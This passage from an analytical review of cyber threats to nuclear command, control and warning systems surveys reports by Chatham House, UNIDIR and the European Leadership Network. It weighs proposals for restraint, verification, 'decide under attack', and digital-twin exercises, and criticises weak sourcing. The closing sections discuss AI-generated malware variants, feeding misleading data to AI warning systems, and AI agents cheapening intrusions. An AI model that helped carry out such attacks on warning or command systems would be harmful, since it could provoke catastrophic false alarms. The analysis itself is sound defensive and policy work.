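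This is some evidence against Futter's prediction that leaders who fear for their weapons will act early, though players in a game have less at stake than real leaders. The vulnerable teams also knew they were vulnerable, so the game did not test what happens when a victim doesn't know.

### Automation

Some of the vulnerable teams tried to protect themselves by letting lower-ranking commanders launch, or by relying on automatic systems. In 2018, Unal and Lewis had warned against handing decisions to machines. They thought AI might help defend networks but would also make nuclear systems more complicated. They were particularly concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's reports without question, which makes spoofing more dangerous.

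In their 2017 chapter, Unal and Lewis describe Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who distrusted his computers in 1983 and correctly judged their warning of American missiles to be false. They concluded from such cases that people should remain responsible for the decision. But a crew trained to doubt its computers might also doubt a genuine warning or order, which is another instance of the always/never dilemma.

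### Remedies and their costs

Unal and Lewis recommend giving leaders more time to decide and involving more people in the decision. This would help against false warnings from almost any cause, but it would disadvantage countries that rely on launch on warning. In another chapter of the UNIDIR book that Borrie and colleagues edited, the Russian physicist Pavel Podvig considers ending launch on warning a more reliable remedy than adding safeguards. He also notes that governments have strongly resisted the change, and warns that states might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis.

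The report also recommends hotlines between governments for cyber incidents. A leader who sees a strange warning could ask the other side about it before acting. Podvig is sceptical of hotlines in general, because each new channel makes the system more complex and adds ways for it to fail, and because in some crises a direct line could make matters worse. An attacker might also try to spoof the hotline, or the other government might lie.

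For command and control, Unal and Lewis favour having both digital and analogue routes, so that one fault does not stop both. Like the backup links that Futter recommends, this makes the system more complicated and means maintaining old equipment. It may still be worthwhile, because malware written for one kind of equipment is unlikely to work on a very different kind.

"Secure by design" means considering cyberattacks from the first drawings of a weapon through its manufacture and maintenance. This is the obvious approach for a new submarine or missile, but it comes too late for equipment already in service. It also conflicts with the aims of intelligence agencies. Unal and Lewis point out that an agency that finds a flaw in widely used software may prefer to keep it secret and use it to attack others, even though telling the manufacturer would make its own country's systems safer.

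The Chatham House report proposes that leaders themselves, not their deputies, practise making decisions with information that may be false. This is one of the report's cheapest proposals, although it takes up the time of very busy people.

### Checking the report's claims

Unal and Lewis write that the likelihood of attempted attacks on nuclear weapons systems is "relatively high" and increasing, but they do not explain what it is high relative to. Later they say that the probabilities are hard to quantify, and propose describing threats in words instead. One can think an event likely without having a number for it. Computer Weekly's *Nuclear weapons' cyber attack risk relatively high, says report* left out the word "attempted" in its headline, which made the claim more alarming, since attempting an attack is much easier than succeeding.

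The report's count of possible conflicts is too low. Unal and Lewis say that nine nuclear-armed states produce at least 18 scenarios with one aggressor and one defender. Nine states make 36 pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2), or 72 combinations if it matters who attacks whom. The words "at least" keep the claim technically true, and many of the pairs, such as Britain and France, are far-fetched. But Unal and Lewis were asking governments to study these scenarios in detail, which would be a much larger job than they suggest.

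Several of the examples have weak sources:

- **The Patriot missiles.** Unal and Lewis write that hackers were reported to have got into German Patriot missiles in Turkey in 2015. They cite two technology news sites, and the headline of one article asks whether it happened. The Patriot is also an air-defence missile and not a nuclear weapon.
- **The Minuteman silos.** They attribute the discovery of internet connections at American silos to a report issued by the Obama administration. Their footnote leads to Blair's newspaper article, in which the finding comes from what officials told him. Their earlier statement that the silos are thought to be particularly vulnerable rests on the same article.
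- **The American directive.** They say that WikiLeaks revealed PPD-20, a secret presidential directive of 2012 on cyber operations. The Guardian published it in June 2013, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The error does not change the contents of the directive, which told agencies to prepare for offensive operations.
- **The Russian submarine.** They describe an autonomous Russian submarine that can launch ballistic missiles, citing a futurist's website and the state news agency Sputnik. The weapon they name, Kanyon, is an underwater drone that carries its own nuclear warhead to the target.

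The report's reasoning about shared computers and doctored parts does not depend on these cases, but the report contains less evidence of attacks on nuclear weapons than its examples suggest. The best evidence comes from tests by the American government. In a 1997 exercise, the National Security Agency found that hackers could get into military telecommunications through commercial software. In 2008 government auditors found poor controls on users and weak encryption at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Neither test is known to have reached a launch system.

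Schneider complains that far too much of the literature on this subject rests on unfounded hypotheses about what hackers can do and how leaders would react. She cites Unal and Lewis among the works that warn of instability, without singling them out. The criticism applies to parts of their report, particularly where it moves from general American preparations for cyber operations to assuming that major states are already targeting nuclear weapons. A defence planner should probably make that assumption, but it is not evidence that such targeting has happened.

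### Unal's later work

Two months after the report, Unal published *Cyber Armageddon* in Chatham House's magazine (Unal, 2018). Despite the title, she was more cautious about who could carry out an attack. She wrote that an attack would need "extraordinary state-level capabilities" because the attacker would have to exploit a range of weaknesses to get into closed networks. An insider could help by planting malware.

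The 2017 chapter was much more alarming, saying that cyber technology gave terrorist groups and small hostile governments unparalleled opportunities for high-impact attacks. The 2018 report took a middle position. It called other states the biggest threat but also warned of cooperation between hackers and organised criminals. The article's view is the most convincing of the three. Lindsay, writing alone in 2019, also stressed how hard it would be to reach a nuclear command system remotely and control it in secret.

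Unal still considered the subject important. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2018) quotes her argument that the suspicion that weapons are unreliable should be enough to make governments reconsider how leaders react to cyber risks in a crisis. A state could come to doubt its weapons even if nobody had attacked it.

She turned next to NATO, with a paper on its space systems in 2019 and a longer study the following year, *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO’s Command, Control and Communication Systems* (Afina, Inverarity and Unal, 2020). The 2020 study is more open about its evidence than the 2018 report. The three researchers explain that most of the public information dates from the Cold War and that they could not verify all of it officially. They supplemented it with what experts and officials told them at meetings where nobody could be quoted by name.

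The problem is complicated for NATO because its members own most of the equipment. The United States and Britain provide its nuclear forces, and five other members host about 150 American bombs. The newest version, the B61-12, has a digital tail kit that makes it more accurate but harder to secure. Some members still use Soviet-era equipment. The alliance's promise of collective defence was written for an armed attack and is difficult to apply to continual intrusions by several attackers, some of whom NATO may be unable to identify.

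Afina and colleagues share Futter's concern about command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. They add that an attack on such a system may be illegal under the laws of war if civilians also use it. They want NATO to work out beforehand what would count as a cyberattack on such a system and what response the law would allow. They argue that all the allies share responsibility for protecting these networks, including those with no nuclear weapons on their soil.

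## European proposals for restraint, 2018 to 2026

In a 2016 magazine article, Futter, an academic, suggested a moratorium on hacking nuclear weapons. Two years later, people with much more political experience took up the idea of restraint through the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, which brings together current and former officials and experts from the United States, Canada, Russia and fifteen European countries. Its conveners come from the ELN, the Munich Security Conference, the Russian International Affairs Council and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

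About forty people signed the first statement by the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (2018), dated 17 February. The conveners were Des Browne, the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger, the former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov and the former US senator Sam Nunn. The other signatories included a former supreme commander of NATO forces in Europe, a former head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, a retired Russian general and a former head of Ukraine's security service. Most had left office, so they could not commit any government. The signatories urged governments to seek "at least informal understandings" about cyber threats to nuclear facilities, warning systems and command systems, starting with "rules of the road", but did not say what the rules should forbid.

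The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Cooperation among Governments to Address Cyber Threats* is more specific. It probably dates from 2019, since the group's conveners describe four years of joint work in it and three in their first statement. Its example of a rule is an "agreement to refrain from using cyberattacks against nuclear weapons systems", including the systems for planning, warning, communications and delivery. It also calls for measures to verify future agreements.

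A promise among the group's own countries would bind Russia, the United States, Britain and France, but not China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Washington could therefore sign and still plan left-of-launch operations against North Korea. This would make the promise easier to accept but would not remove the precedent that worried Futter.

### Many small measures

In the European Leadership Network's *Apocalypse now* (2019), Julia Berghofer focused on what governments could do at home. She wanted every state that has nuclear weapons, hosts NATO's or runs a civil nuclear programme to assess the cyber resilience of its systems each year. She also wanted governments and their suppliers to share information about weaknesses and adopt common security standards, and nuclear-armed states to say publicly that this work is a top priority. These measures don't require governments to trust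 their rivals, but they also do nothing to stop a government from hacking a rival's systems.

Two months later Futter explained why he preferred an "edifice" of separate measures to a single treaty. Governments do not agree on what "cyber" means, so they would struggle to agree on what a treaty should control. The threats also differ too much for one remedy. Better passwords, training and network security would stop many intrusions that no treaty could, and he thought states might have to live with the theft of nuclear secrets. He proposed that governments hire experts to try to break into their own systems, known as red-teaming, share warnings, and discuss the scenarios most likely to lead to nuclear use.

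Futter also recommended banning attacks on certain targets instead of limiting "cyber-weapons". Governments can count missiles under a treaty, but code can be copied in seconds and hidden anywhere, and a program that finds weaknesses is as useful to a defender as to an attacker. Governments can define targets such as missiles and warning radars, but it is harder to decide whether a ban should cover a satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces.

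### A promise that is hard to check

If Russia and the United States promised not to attack each other's command systems, a Russian technician who then found foreign code in a radar station's computer could not tell whether the Americans had broken their promise. Code planted for spying can look like preparation for sabotage, and the technician could not even tell whether the code was American.

The two governments could forbid all intrusions, including spying. That would remove the ambiguity, but they would have to give up intelligence they value, some of which may be reassuring, such as evidence that the other side is not preparing to launch. Inspection would also be risky, because inspectors would need to know how a command network is built to judge whether it has been compromised, and that knowledge would help an attacker.

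In December 2020 American officials discovered intruders in the networks of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads. Wilfred Wan of UNIDIR later wrote for the European Leadership Network that there was no indication of any effect on weapons functions. Unal and Afina (2020) cited the intrusion in *How to Deter Cyberattacks on Nuclear Weapons Systems*, which reported on a Chatham House survey of more than 80 experts. The experts disagreed about how best to deter such operations.

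*The Cyber–Nuclear Nexus*, a UNIDIR report by Wan, Kastelic and Krabill (2021), recommended that states declare restraint even though it is difficult to verify, perhaps beginning with a few assets such as early-warning systems or the communications of missile submarines. Non-binding declarations could later lead to formal agreements. Governments could also notify one another of large cyber exercises, as they do with conventional ones.

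Wan and colleagues point to two precedents, neither very close. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to cause "destruction or damage" to each other's nuclear installations. This wording could cover hacking, but the agreement was written for sites such as reactors and enrichment plants. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to steal each other's intellectual property by hacking. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise.

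According to a New York Times report that Wan and colleagues cite, President Biden's aides sought an agreement with Russia in June 2021 to put nuclear command systems off-limits to cyberattack in peacetime. Even a peacetime ban could hinder wartime attacks, because an attacker usually has to plant malware long before a war.

An unverifiable promise can still give officials a reason to refuse a proposed operation and make getting caught more damaging diplomatically. But it has the least effect on a government that thinks it can secretly disarm a rival, which Gartzke and Lindsay consider the most dangerous case.

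### Deciding under attack

Kier, Rand and Thies (2022) wrote *"Hacking" Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* for the young researchers' branch of Deep Cuts, a project of German, American and Russian arms-control specialists. They doubted that a complete ban would be credible, because a state that was certain of an imminent nuclear attack and could prevent it by hacking would hardly keep a promise not to. They proposed instead that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promise one another restraint and allow only a head of state or government to authorise a cyberattack on another's nuclear command system. The rule would also cover systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

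This promise is more realistic, though no easier for outsiders to check. It would mainly serve to stop an intelligence agency or military commander from starting a nuclear crisis without the leader's knowledge. To make it work, Kier and colleagues wanted American and Russian officers to meet and compare how each side assesses the risks of a cyber operation before approving it.

They also proposed that the United States and Russia replace launch on warning with a posture called "decide under attack". After a warning, a president could still order retaliation before the missiles arrived, but could tell the forces to wait until a warhead had exploded before carrying it out. If nothing exploded, the president could cancel the order. A spoofed warning would then be much less likely to start a war.

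The drawback is that a real attack might destroy some silo-based missiles before they were launched. Kier and colleagues think this risk is worth taking, since Russia has many mobile missiles and the United States could rely more on its submarines. Relying less on silos would also reduce the incentive to hack. An attacker gains little from disabling a command system unless it follows with a physical strike, which achieves less if most of the missiles are hidden.

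Decide under attack offers less protection against a disabling attack. Either the order has to survive the explosions or the cancellation has to reach the crews, and an intruder who has damaged the communications could prevent both. Leaders would need great confidence in those communications before they agreed to wait.

The brief appeared in January 2022, when the two governments were holding regular talks on strategic stability. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the United States suspended the talks.

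### Guardrails and digital twins

The ELN's next large project relied less on agreement between rivals. In *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, Bianco and Paul (2024) considered how six emerging and disruptive technologies might affect nuclear decisions when used together: AI, autonomous weapons and drones, cyber operations, anti-satellite weapons, deepfakes and quantum technologies. For example, a forged video might seem more believable if hackers had also altered the data on a warning screen.

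After a series of expert workshops, they produced a checklist, the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)*. It pairs recommended measures, or guardrails, with questions that a government can ask itself. The entry on cyberattacks deals with systems that use the new technologies to help with warning or decisions, such as an AI program that sorts radar data for a warning crew. Bianco and Paul fear that an intruder might steal data from such a program, feed it false data or shut it down. The entry contains four guardrails:

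- **Testing for weaknesses.** The government should have specialists attack the system, scan it for known flaws and rehearse possible intrusions.
- **A fail-safe review.** This is a wider examination of whether a cyberattack could compromise the weapons, the command system or the warning system.
- **Good security practice.** Programmers should write secure code and encrypt sensitive data, and engineers should divide the network so that an intruder cannot move freely through it.
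- **Continuous monitoring.** Operators should establish what normal behaviour looks like, so that they notice departures from it quickly.

The first three are sensible and fairly uncontroversial. The fourth includes automated responses to suspicious activity, which could be dangerous in a nuclear command system. A program could mistake a genuine launch order for an intrusion and block it, preserving negative control but undermining positive control.

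The framework includes no standard for judging the answers to its questions. For example, an official could answer "very" to the question of how comprehensively the government conducts its fail-safe reviews, without showing anyone the evidence. The framework is most useful to a government that already wants to find its own weaknesses. According to the ELN's later work, the United States carried out a fail-safe review under Biden, but by April 2025 the other four nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT had not done the same.

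Under crisis stability, not in its entry on cyberattacks, the European Leadership Network proposes that states pledge not to attack adversaries' NC3 systems and make sure that every level of government and the military keeps the pledge. The wording covers more than hacking, so it would also rule out bombing a command bunker. This makes sense, because an enemy that loses its command system may panic whatever destroyed it. But it goes further than the Leadership Group's proposal, and governments that plan to strike an enemy's command posts in a war are unlikely to agree.

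In April 2025 the ELN and the AI and Cyber Futures Institute proposed rehearsing such crises with digital twins, which are virtual models of real systems, updated with data from them. Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, suggested that nuclear-armed states build twins of their command networks and decision-making. Officials could simulate a cyberattack and see which warnings or messages failed. They could also replay an old crisis, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and change one detail to see whether it would have ended differently.

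Experts tested a basic prototype between October 2024 and February 2025. It covered offensive cyber capabilities, AI and deepfakes, and replicated parts of high-level decision-making. Pogrebna and colleagues describe the preliminary findings as encouraging but give no measured results. A frightened president's decisions are also much harder to model than a network. The researchers acknowledge that nuclear crises are too rare to provide much data. A simulation cannot make up for this, because it shows what follows from its designers' assumptions about an adversary without testing whether those assumptions are right.

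Pogrebna and colleagues warn that states might also use a digital twin to plan a nuclear war or to justify striking first. Spies would want an accurate model of a command network, so it would need to be protected as well as the network itself. The researchers suggest running twins offline, but that makes it harder to supply the live data that is supposed to distinguish them from ordinary simulations.

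### Threatening nuclear retaliation

Governments have also tried to deter attacks by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the extreme circumstances that might lead to nuclear use. Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed for nuclear use in response to attacks on critical sites that would undermine its ability to respond with nuclear weapons. In 2021 Britain reserved the right to review its promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states if emerging technologies posed a threat comparable to chemical or biological weapons.

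Experts disagree about whether the British wording covers hacking. Eva-Nour Repussard of BASIC thinks it suggests a possible nuclear response to a severe cyberattack on national infrastructure. Tom Plant of RUSI said he "would not interpret it to include cyber-attacks in isolation", quoted in RUSI's *Britain changes policy so it can use nuclear weapons*. He thought cyber was no longer an emerging technology.

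Writers for the European Leadership Network (ELN) mostly agree that making such threats is a bad idea, but differ over the reasons and the alternative. In the ELN's *Deterrence of non-nuclear strategic threats* (2024), Berghofer argues that making such threats conflicts with the nuclear powers' commitment to reduce the role of nuclear weapons, and may encourage other countries to want them. She also worries that politicians who think nuclear weapons can deter any new threat will neglect other defences. In a December 2023 policy brief, she had recommended making national resilience the main protection.

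Repussard (2024), in *Nuclear posture and cyber threats*, argues that nobody would believe a threat of military retaliation for a cyberattack. Even serious cyberattacks such as Stuxnet have not led to such retaliation, and a government can rarely be certain who ordered an attack. In 2018, for example, Russian military hackers disguised an attack on the Winter Olympics in South Korea as the work of North Korea. Repussard would prefer that governments make attacks too difficult to be worthwhile and prepare to recover from those that succeed. She suggests that France and the United States could maintain deterrence if hackers disabled Britain's submarines.

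Her best argument is that the attacker is hard to identify. She also cites the record number of cyberattacks on Britain in 2023, but this is weaker evidence, because the threat of nuclear retaliation was meant to prevent a catastrophe, not ordinary hacking. No such catastrophe has happened, but nobody can tell whether the threat is the reason.

Verena Jackson concludes in the European Leadership Network's *The unintended consequences of deterring cyber attacks through nuclear weapons* (2025) that the law, too, might limit nuclear deterrence of cyberattacks to exceptional cases. A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and a cyberattack would probably have to cause similar damage to count as one. The state would need strong evidence of who was responsible, and its response would have to be proportionate and distinguish between soldiers and civilians.

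In *Nuclear vs cyber deterrence* (European Leadership Network, 2024), Nikita Gryazin calls for Britain to invest more in defensive and offensive cyber capabilities and less in nuclear deterrence. This would make Britain less dependent on nuclear threats. But rivals might see the offensive capabilities as a threat to their nuclear systems, so the proposal would work best alongside a promise not to interfere with those systems.

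These writers mainly consider attacks on a country as a whole. The case for a nuclear threat is stronger when the target is the nuclear command system, because a government that loses that system may be unable to retaliate. Identifying the attacker is just as serious a problem in that case, and leaders would have less time to solve it.

### The position in late 2026

As of December 2026, no nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have promised not to hack another's nuclear command system. The reported American approach to Russia in 2021 is the closest any government is known to have come. In March 2026, the European Leadership Network reprinted the commentaries by Repussard, Gryazin and Jackson in its collection *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times*.

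The ELN's researchers expect AI to make attacks on NC3 easier to carry out and harder to recognise. Bianco and Paul suggest attackers could use machine learning to produce many new versions of malware every day. Pogrebna and colleagues are more concerned about AI inside the warning system, where an intruder could feed it misleading data until it mistook harmless activity for an attack. They call this risk "poorly understood". Both papers are forecasts, and neither example comes from an experiment on a real warning system.

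In 2018, Unal thought that an attack on nuclear weapons would need extraordinary state-level capabilities, partly because hacking closed networks took so much skill. AI agents have since weakened that assumption. They can now do much of the work of breaking into ordinary internet-connected systems, so skilled hacking of these systems no longer requires a large team of human experts and will probably become cheaper. But success against civilian systems is not evidence that agents can enter a closed nuclear network. An attacker would still need a way in, such as an insider or a doctored update, and detailed knowledge of secret and unusual equipment. A state that already had both might now need fewer people to exploit them. Defenders can use the same agents to search an update for flaws before loading it onto a submarine, and they have the advantage of testing it on the real equipment.
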